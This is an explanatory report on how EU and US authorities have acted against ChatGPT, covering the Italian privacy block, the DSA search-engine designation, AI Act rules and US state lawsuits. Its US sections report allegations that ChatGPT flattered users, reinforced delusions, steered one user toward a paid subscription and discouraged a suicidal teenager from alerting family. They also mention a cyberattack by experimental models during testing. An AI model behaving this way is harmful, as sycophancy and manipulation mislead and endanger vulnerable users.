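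Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate within days. On April 11 the Garante set conditions for lifting it, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. People could now ask OpenAI to delete false information about them, but the company said it had no technical means of correcting such information. OpenAI could make all these changes without retraining the model.

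In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak, began training without establishing a legal basis, informed users poorly, had no system for checking ages, and had not carried out an earlier information campaign. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. If so, it had earned less than €1 million there, and the authority had acted against a product with many users but very little income.

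The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the entire decision, including the fine, on March 18, 2026, because the wrong country's authority had issued it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the authority in that establishment's country. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings three weeks earlier and argued that it could still punish violations already complete by the date of that recognition. The judge held that the Garante had begun lawfully but should have passed the case to Ireland, as other national authorities had done with theirs.

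The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Its reasons became public only on May 28, 2026, according to PPC Land. The Garante has taken its own decision down from its website, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now contains only a notice that the removal is temporary.

OpenAI's expansion therefore reduced one kind of pressure. Each national authority could act on its own territory until OpenAI opened an office in the EU, after which a single authority took the lead. A company can open an office in Dublin without a very large user base, but a start-up with no European staff remains exposed to every national authority.

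### Reach in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has its own category of systemic risk, which applies to models rather than services. Developers must evaluate models in this category, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

The main test is a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When negotiators agreed on this figure, Fortune (2023) reported that experts thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it. But the Commission may also place a model in the category by decision, and Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should weigh. Most of the criteria are technical, such as the number of parameters, the training data and results on benchmarks. Two concern adoption:

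- the model's reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure

The Commission does not appear to have classed any model as a systemic risk because of its number of users. It has had little reason to, since the leading developers' models already exceed the compute threshold. The user criteria would matter for a model that was trained with less compute than the threshold and then became very popular. The criterion on business users would also help in assessing a company such as Anthropic, because its customers are mostly firms and a count of consumers would understate its importance.

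Amendments in 2026 gave user numbers a further role in deciding who supervises an AI system. The EU adopted them on June 29, and the new division of powers took effect on August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside services that the Commission has designated under the DSA as very large online platforms or search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* specifies that a system can also be the designated service itself, as ChatGPT is. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI used in law enforcement, border management and the courts.

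The AI Office would supervise ChatGPT even if it had few users, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. Designation matters more for a chatbot that runs on another company's model. National authorities would ordinarily supervise such a service under the AI Act, but the AI Office would take over once the service entered the DSA's top tier.

The Commission thus enforces both laws against ChatGPT. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026), a media-law researcher in Hamburg, suggests a workable division in which the AI Act could deal with risks in the model and the DSA with the service as people use it. The two sets of duties don't fit together neatly, though, and in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects companies to find places where they overlap and perhaps conflict.

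### Five counts and a missed deadline

OpenAI publishes the user counts that the DSA requires for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web:

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
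| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT search's user count rose from just under the threshold to well over twice that number between one report and the next.

The Commission said in October 2025 that it was assessing the new number. In a written answer of February 2, 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told members of the European Parliament that it aimed to finish in the first quarter (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, reported that the assessment was still open at the end of April, when OpenAI published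 its figure of about 159 million. At the end of July, Stan (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules*, reported that a decision could come in August, and it came on August 31.

The European Commission has given ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

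The Commission took ten months after the October count to designate ChatGPT, which was unusually long. In 2023 it designated its first group of large services a little over two months after they had to publish their user numbers. Facebook was clearly a platform and Google a search engine, but the Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT fitted any of the law's categories.

Pressure from Washington may also have contributed to the delay. The US government portrays the DSA as unfair to American companies. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) notes that Washington had imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in technology regulation and was preparing a trade investigation. The Commission is a political body as well as the DSA's enforcer, so it can slow a case for diplomatic reasons. But it fined X in December 2025, during the ChatGPT assessment, so it was willing to anger Washington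 at the time. The legal difficulty explains the delay well enough on its own, though it does not rule out US pressure.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's brief public reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

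The wording about format gives the strongest support for the Commission's classification. Legislators did not require a list of links, so a paragraph that summarizes ten websites can count as a search result. Mast considers the classification defensible for this reason, and because many people use chatbots as search engines. A Commission official told Stieffatre that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send users to websites. The official added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X.

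The word "intermediary" poses a harder problem. The DSA recognizes three kinds of intermediary, which transmit other people's information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it at a user's request. Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of them. When it answers, it produces text that no third party supplied. Mast agrees that lawmakers wrote the DSA with a view to services that spread other people's content, and that some provisions fit a chatbot poorly as a result.

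One argument on Verfassungsblog for closing the gap is that ChatGPT is a host, since it stores what users tell it and draws on this in later answers. That reasoning would probably also make a host of almost any online service with user accounts, including a bank or a language course, because it stores something its users typed. A stronger reply is that the DSA expressly covers search engines, which have never fitted the three kinds well either. If Google Search is an intermediary when it displays excerpts from other people's pages, ChatGPT does something similar when it retrieves and summarizes pages. The comparison is weaker when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training.

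OpenAI made it easier for the Commission to designate ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. The user count OpenAI published under those rules put ChatGPT in the top tier.

### What the duties could mean for ChatGPT's answers

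The DSA lets the company choose its measures, so it does not list what ChatGPT must say or refuse. The Commission has not yet judged any chatbot's risk assessment, and the duties' requirements for the model's behavior will depend on which risks the Commission takes seriously.

ChatGPT's choice of sources is its most direct link to search. It selects and ranks a few websites and cites some of them, and a newspaper that it leaves out loses readers. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to have to assess how this affects media pluralism, which the DSA names among the fundamental rights at risk. According to research by the company TollBit, cited by Verfassungsblog, users of AI chatbots click through to sources 95.7% less often than users of traditional search. A trade association of news publishers, who have an interest in the matter, made the figure public. OpenAI could respond with more prominent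 links or a wider range of sources, but the DSA does not require it to pay publishers.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, because the DSA gives researchers access to data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

The Commission set a precedent for elections in 2024, when it published guidelines for large platforms and search engines that also covered generative AI. They recommended basing answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and warning users that the answers may contain errors. A company may choose other measures if they work as well. For ChatGPT, the guidelines would most obviously apply to questions about where or how to vote, because a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. It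 is harder to decide whether ChatGPT may offer opinions on parties, and a developer would have to weigh any restriction against users' freedom to receive information.

Designating ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform leaves the Commission with fewer rules to enforce on protecting minors. The DSA's article on minors, which includes a ban on showing them advertising based on profiling, applies to online platforms but not to search engines. OpenAI must still assess and reduce risks to children, and the DSA mentions age verification and parental controls as possible measures. But the Commission would have to show that OpenAI's measures were inadequate, which takes longer than showing that it broke a ban.

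Mental well-being concerns the widest range of model behavior, including how the model answers someone who is suicidal, whether it encourages delusions, and whether it is sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. OpenAI had published its own estimates of users in distress, so it could hardly leave these risks out of its assessment. It also could not safely name them and do little about them, which is what the Commission accused Meta of doing in December 2026.

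OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. According to Slaughter and May, the company says it labels them clearly, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what the model writes. An auditor could now test that last claim, for example by comparing answers about a product before and after its maker buys advertising.

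It is less clear how the duty to offer recommendations without profiling would apply. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that nobody has settled when a chatbot counts as recommending something. If choosing sources for an answer counts as a recommendation, OpenAI might have to offer answers that ignore everything ChatGPT has learned about the user.

The duty to assess risks before introducing a critical new function could burden OpenAI more than Meta. Social networks rarely change their basic design, but AI developers replace their models several times a year, and a new model can behave differently in every conversation. If each replacement counts as a critical new function, OpenAI will need a European risk assessment before each major release.

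Verfassungsblog cites estimates of the yearly or total cost of complying for one large platform. They range from $150 million, by an industry association's research center, to €260 million a year, by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Even the higher figure is below 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. A breach could cost more, because a fine of 6% of that revenue would be $3 billion.

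### Chat without a search

Most of these examples assume that the duties cover ordinary conversation, but that is uncertain. OpenAI counted only people who used the search features, and many conversations don't involve a web search. In December 2025, a cross-party group of European lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps, according to MLex.

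On the narrow reading, the DSA's extra duties apply only when ChatGPT searches. The legal definition requires a search of websites, and helping with a poem or discussing a breakup does not involve one. Snapchat is a precedent, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, because the Commission designated it for its social-networking functions and not for its messaging.

The broad reading starts from the designation, which names ChatGPT and not ChatGPT search. The Commission called the whole product a hybrid service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see no sign that it separated the functions. They add that Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems", which may include chat. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the assessment has to cover how OpenAI designed and trained the model, because this affects the information people receive.

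If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that life is not worth living, the narrow reading would apply the top tier's duties to the conversation if the model looks up a crisis line before replying, but not if it replies from its training alone. It would be strange for a law about risks to minors and mental health to depend on that difference, particularly as the conversation without a search may be more dangerous. The narrow reading would also give OpenAI a reason to let the model search less often on sensitive subjects.

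The Snapchat precedent is also weaker than it looks. Snapchat's messaging feature carries private messages between people, which the DSA generally does not regulate. A ChatGPT user is writing to a system that OpenAI controls, not to another person.

Still, a court would have to start from the definition, and a company can fairly object to duties that the legislators never wrote for its product. The Commission may be able to avoid this dispute for a while, because the same model writes answers with and without a search. Retraining it to treat distressed users better would usually change both kinds of answer. An outside safeguard, such as a filter on search results, would change only the answers that use search, so the difference between the readings will matter most if OpenAI chooses safeguards of that kind.

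### Gemini, Claude and the other assistants

Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be designated as soon as they cross the threshold, and Burges Salmon advises companies to treat designation as a question of "when". Virkkunen said the Commission would not hesitate to designate any platform that met the threshold. But Google and Anthropic do not appear to publish EU user counts for Gemini and Claude comparable to OpenAI's.

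Gemini is the most likely candidate. With 1 billion monthly users worldwide, it would reach 45 million if 4.5% of them lived in the EU, which has 5% to 6% of the world's population. This calculation is rough because the Gemini app may be less popular in Europe than elsewhere, and a DSA count might include only people who use its search functions.

Claude probably has fewer EU users. OpenAI claimed in early 2026 that no other AI app drew more than a sixth of ChatGPT's visits, and a sixth of ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users would be about 27 million. Visits are a poor measure of users, however, because the DSA counts someone who opens an app once a month the same as someone who opens it every day. Gemini could therefore pass the threshold despite having far fewer visits than ChatGPT. Anthropic's business customers add to its revenue but not necessarily to its user count, so Anthropic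 may remain outside the tier even though it now earns more than OpenAI.

Some assistants already fall partly under the top tier of rules because they belong to a designated service. Google's AI-written summaries appear in Google Search, and Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into Bing. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including false answers about elections. Grok came under investigation through X. The host's user numbers matter more for such products than the assistant's own, so even a chatbot with few users can enter the top tier on the day it launches.

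A stand-alone chatbot can avoid designation for longer, at least if its developer denies that it is a search engine and does not publish a user count. The Commission may rely on other information, but it would then have to prove both that the chatbot is a search engine and that it has enough users to be designated. After the ChatGPT decision, a developer whose chatbot searches the web will find it harder to deny that it is a search engine.

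### A separate test for gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's competition law for "gatekeepers", companies that control how businesses reach their customers online. It does not list generative AI among the services it regulates, but it does list search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore think it is no longer far-fetched that ChatGPT could be designated a gatekeeper, though they note that the test is more demanding than the DSA's.

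The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It has a market value of at least €75 billion, or EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, and offers the service in at least three EU countries.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

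Investors value OpenAI at several times the €75 billion threshold. It should also have enough business users, because a search engine's business users are the firms whose websites are in its index. But it does not yet meet the three-year condition. ChatGPT search was far below 45 million users in 2024. It exceeded that number in 2025, when it averaged 120.4 million monthly users over six months, which would make a yearly average of 60.2 million even with no users in the other six. If the DMA count resembles the DSA count, OpenAI will have three qualifying years at the end of 2027, and the presumption could apply from early 2028. The Commission can designate it sooner, but only after a market investigation.

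Gatekeeper duties include a ban on search engines favoring their owners' other products in rankings, which could limit how ChatGPT recommends a shop or travel service that OpenAI runs. These duties have little to do with how ChatGPT handles suicide or elections.

For now the DMA may help OpenAI. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors, and chatbots with search functions can qualify if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal. Being classed as a search engine can therefore give OpenAI access to Google's data under the DMA, as well as duties under the Digital Services Act.

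### An early block and a late designation

| | Italian order | DSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at first action | More than 100 million users worldwide | 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search when the assessment began |
| Time since launch | 4 months | 35 months to the assessment, 45 to the designation |
| Trigger | Press reports of a data leak | The user count, once the Commission had classed ChatGPT as a search engine |
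| Instrument | Emergency order, then a fine | Designation, with fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| Behavior demanded | Age checks, and a remedy for false statements about people | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks |
| Result | Age confirmation and opt-outs; a court annulled the fine | Duties from January 2027 |

Italy's block, the harsher measure, came first, when ChatGPT had a small fraction of its present audience and almost no Italian revenue. This fits the prediction that bans come early or not at all. ChatGPT's growth then brought broader and more lasting duties, but slowly, and only after officials had found a legal category for the product.

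A national authority could still suddenly block a popular chatbot. The Garante had not measured ChatGPT's popularity before it acted, and in 2025 it moved just as quickly against DeepSeek. The GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months if it sees an urgent need, even when another country's authority has the lead. Blocking ChatGPT today would cut off far more people than in 2023, many of whom rely on it for work, and the authority would have to defend the decision to them.

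## ChatGPT and the US states: letters, subpoenas and lawsuits

The state attorneys general who have acted against ChatGPT relied mainly on consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots, the same kind they had used against Meta. Within fourteen months they went from warning a dozen companies to suing OpenAI.

In August 2025, a group of 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and nine others after internal documents showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). ChatGPT, which had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, was not the main subject of this first warning.

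### The letter of December 2025

A group of 42 state attorneys general (2025) sent a longer letter on December 9, when OpenAI's latest published count was more than 800 million weekly users. Its thirteen addressees ranged from Apple, Google and Microsoft to small makers of companion chatbots, including Chai AI and Nomi AI. The attorneys general cited five fatal incidents, at least two of which involved ChatGPT, as well as poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalizations for psychosis.

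They wanted the companies to curb sycophantic and "delusional" answers. They defined sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which may lead a model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. They defined a "delusional output" as any answer that is false or likely to mislead, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as humanlike. This second definition is broad enough to cover both telling a frightened man that spies are watching him and getting the date of a battle wrong.

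The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong. As evidence, the attorneys general cited a 2024 research paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and OpenAI's account of a spring 2025 update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. They warned in particular against giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

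If they are right, success makes sycophancy harder to avoid, because a popular chatbot collects more of this feedback, though its developer doesn't have to train on all of it. Developers would find it hard to give up human feedback entirely, because they also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The attorneys general did not ask them to give it up.

### Sixteen demands

The letter asked each company to commit to sixteen changes by January 16, 2026. Sorted by what they would affect, they are:

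| Area | Demands |
|---|---|
| Training | Policies on sycophantic and delusional answers, with mandatory instruction for the people who rate answers; policies against manipulative "dark patterns" in what the model writes |
| Testing | Safety tests before release; outside audits, child-safety assessments and early access for independent researchers |
| Product | A recall procedure; a permanent on-screen warning; no answers on children's accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents; a protocol for alerting police, parents or mental health professionals; conversations suited to the user's age |
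| Disclosure | A public log of incidents and fixes; notices to affected users; reports on training data and likely weaknesses; test results before each rollout |
| Management | Separation of revenue optimization from safety decisions; named executives responsible for safety; complaint channels and protection for employees who raise concerns |

Only three of the sixteen, those on dark patterns, children's accounts and the user's age, directly concern what a model writes. The rest concern a company's testing, reporting and management. None sets a maximum rate of sycophantic answers or a method for measuring that rate, so two companies could both claim to comply while their chatbots behaved very differently.

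The number of notices required depends heavily on how the demand's terms are defined. Companies were to promptly notify users who had received a potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answer. If each of 800 million users got one answer a week, and one answer in a thousand met that description, OpenAI would have to send 800,000 notices a week. It would first have to find those answers, and if it could detect them that reliably, it would do better to block them.

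For recalls, the attorneys general referred companies to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of household goods. Whether a recipient can recall a model depends on how it released the model. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can replace a faulty model within days, as it did in spring 2025. Meta had also released models that anyone can download, and it cannot take back copies people have already made.

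Users may object to a recall as well. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers. Some who complained missed the warmth that critics called sycophancy.

In two of their demands on management, the attorneys general treated commercial success as a cause of the problem. They wanted companies to judge employees and leaders by safety "instead of just user growth or revenue", and to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety. The letter's one sentence on that separation doesn't explain how it would work. It would be difficult in practice, because a thumbs-up is a sign both that an answer was good and that the user is likely to come back, so deciding how much such feedback counts in training affects both safety and revenue.

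A letter of this kind is not legally binding, but the attorneys general wrote that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing laws on warnings, defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They were also defending their right to enforce such laws. In November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 36 attorneys general had asked Congress not to suspend state regulation of AI. The article suggests that other states could adapt Kentucky's complaint to their own consumer-protection statutes.

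### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed the December letter and sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. At the time, OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT's audience was about 900 million weekly users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also mentions a criminal investigation, which prosecutors opened after reading ChatGPT conversations of a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

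The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It mainly alleges deception. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman compared GPT-5 to a team of experts with doctorates. Florida contrasts these claims with accounts of suicides, shootings, a fatal drug combination, invented legal cases and bad tax advice. Other counts allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

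Florida's complaint states that OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years. The state argues that OpenAI did not earn this success, because it deceived users and exploited their data and safety. Florida also cites the size of ChatGPT's audience in the state, which it puts at millions of people, including tens of thousands of children under 13, to help establish that a Florida court has jurisdiction.

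The number of users could affect the penalty too. A court can impose up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. If the court counted one violation per misled user, as the New Mexico jury did for Meta's young users, every million users would add:

1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion

That is a fifth of OpenAI's annualized revenue. A court might count far fewer violations. The same method gives a maximum penalty of $100 million for a chatbot with 10,000 users in Florida.

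In their December letter, the attorneys general described sycophancy as an unintended side effect, but Florida calls it a deliberate feature that keeps people talking, produces training data and sells subscriptions. Its best example is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks developing a worthless mathematical theory with ChatGPT's encouragement. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that the work required a paid subscription, and he bought one at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversation and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

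Even an extreme conversation cannot show on its own what OpenAI intended for all users. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is the right answer to many questions, and the ratio doesn't show how often it was the wrong one. OpenAI has publicly admitted that it made ChatGPT too flattering by mistake, which supports the account in the December letter. An internal document linking flattery to subscriptions would support Florida's account.

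Much of Florida's evidence comes from newspapers, academic studies and the complaints of bereaved families. The states suing Meta could compare the company's own research with its public statements. Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored its scientists' warnings, but would need testimony or documents to prove this.

The complaint also uses the Model Spec, the document OpenAI publishes to govern how ChatGPT should behave. Florida argues that its courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, the company's parent organization, partly because the foundation publishes this document. Publishing rules lets outsiders hold a developer to them, and under Florida's theory it may also expose the developer's parent organization to lawsuits.

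### The multistate subpoena

On June 12, OpenAI confirmed that a coalition of states was investigating it. New York Attorney General Letitia James had issued a subpoena, and New York and California led the inquiry, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. James asked for documents on advertising, how the company attracts and retains users, health data, minors and older people, and internal policies for the models. Newsroom America reports that 42 states are participating.

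These documents could supply what Florida lacked. Records on user retention might show whether OpenAI's staff knew that agreeable answers kept people coming back, and internal policies might show what they did about it. The subpoena did not demand any change in ChatGPT, but it may affect the company more than the December letter did, because a subpoena is legally binding and the letter was only a request.

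ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that the news broke a few days after OpenAI filed documents for its first public stock offering. The Associated Press, which wrote the story, asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no reply, so no official reason for the timing is available. An investigation hurts a company most when it is seeking investors, which would be a motive for sending the subpoena then. But the states' deadline for replies to the December letter had passed in January, and five months is an ordinary interval between unsatisfactory answers and a subpoena. Anthropic was also preparing an offering, but the reported subpoena did not go to it.

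### Eight lawsuits in one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. ChatGPT had between 1 billion and 1.2 billion weekly users at the time, judging by OpenAI's figures for early September and early November. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight complaints share large passages and that the states have the same counsel. They suggest that the August settlement with Meta may have made the attorneys general more eager to sue.

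The states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it and talk to it for longer. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told the chatbot. The legal claim is that OpenAI knew of such risks and misled consumers about them.

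According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the complaints describe ChatGPT as the world's most popular chatbot, with nearly half of the American market. A deception claim does not depend on market share, but a large share helps the states argue that the harm is widespread and that OpenAI profited from it. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Idaho wrote that OpenAI's revenues had "come at great cost to the public" and included a plausible threat of civilizational collapse among those costs.

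The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. According to Reuters, as quoted by Newsroom America, they also asked courts to bar OpenAI from working on self-improving models until it could guarantee that such models were "aligned with human values". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes this request to only some of the suits.

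A judge would have trouble applying such an order. Self-improvement could mean a model that rewrites itself without supervision, or one that helps OpenAI's engineers build its successor. There is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about those values. The judge might instead ask whether a model follows OpenAI's Model Spec, which is written down. But GPT-5 did not always behave as desired in OpenAI's tests, and someone would still have to decide what rate of compliance was enough.

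The request also has only a loose connection to consumer deception. A court can order a company to stop making false claims about safety, and it can probably require safeguards that make the claims true. It is much less certain that a court can stop research on future models for that reason. The judge in New Mexico refused to restrict Meta's recommendation algorithm, partly because its competitors would have kept theirs, and OpenAI could make the same argument.

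Two larger states followed. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on November 16, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by experimental models during testing, not conversations with users, but it too alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about safety and has a culture that puts growth first. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any state's suit.

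### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says it takes the states' concerns seriously and already protects young users. By June 2026 it had introduced parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages, and had banned advertising aimed at children. In August it released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as suicide and sex. The Associated Press, in the article Fortune published, noted that the allegations in the October suits may all concern events before this release.

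New safeguards would not excuse past deception, for which a court can still impose penalties, but they could weaken the case for ordering further changes. The states replied that it was far from clear whether the current version was any less dangerous. A week before the states sued, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, had found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

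OpenAI also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are a reasonable reply to a comparison with Instagram but a weak one to the most serious allegations, which involve a small number of heavy users. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day with ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average.

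OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called for "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta had made a similar appeal. The argument is stronger for chatbots because they are easier to replace. The December letter treated companies across the industry alike, but an attorney general cannot pass a law and has to sue companies one case at a time. OpenAI may also expect to bear the cost of common rules more easily than its smaller competitors would, as Stigler's theory predicts, but it has a sincere reason to want them even if it does not.

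Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. The states' focus on deception guards against this defense. They can challenge what OpenAI said in its advertisements without asking a court to punish what ChatGPT wrote, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Their proposed remedies are more vulnerable, because an order about what ChatGPT may say regulates the answers themselves. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a family's suit against Character.AI, a federal judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

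The other likely defense is that the people who came to harm were already in crisis. OpenAI has said that its models repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it cooperated with the police in two Florida shooting cases. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or 90,000 in a billion. ChatGPT's user base is large enough that many users would die by suicide even if the chatbot influenced nobody, so a list of deaths proves little about cause.

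The content of the conversations is better evidence. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in 2025, and according to his parents' complaint, ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. OpenAI can still argue that he would have died anyway, but the size of its audience doesn't explain such a response. The states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to win their deception claims. They would have to show that OpenAI misled people about the risk, which is easier. Florida's negligence and product-defect counts require proof of causation.

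### Why the states singled out OpenAI

| | December letter | Florida's suit | Multistate subpoena | Eight-state suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users at the time | More than 800 million | About 900 million | About 900 million | 1 to 1.2 billion |
| Time since launch | 36 months | 42 months | 42 months | 46 months |
| Trigger | Deaths, and chatbots' conversations with children | Suicides and shootings | No stated reason | Alleged harm to users, safety claims and a testing incident |
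| Targets | 13 addressees | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Behavior demanded | Less sycophancy, and safeguards for children | Honest claims about risk, and parental consent for data from children under 13 | Documents only | Changes to ChatGPT, and limits on self-improving models |
| Result by early December 2026 | New protections for teenagers, not clearly because of the letter | No ruling | Investigation open | No ruling |

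User growth does not explain the timing well. ChatGPT's audience grew by a quarter to a half between the December letter and the October suits, while official action went from a request to lawsuits by nine states. ChatGPT had also passed 100 million users in early 2023 without a comparable official response. In 2025, however, families, reporters and prosecutors made public the conversations behind particular deaths.

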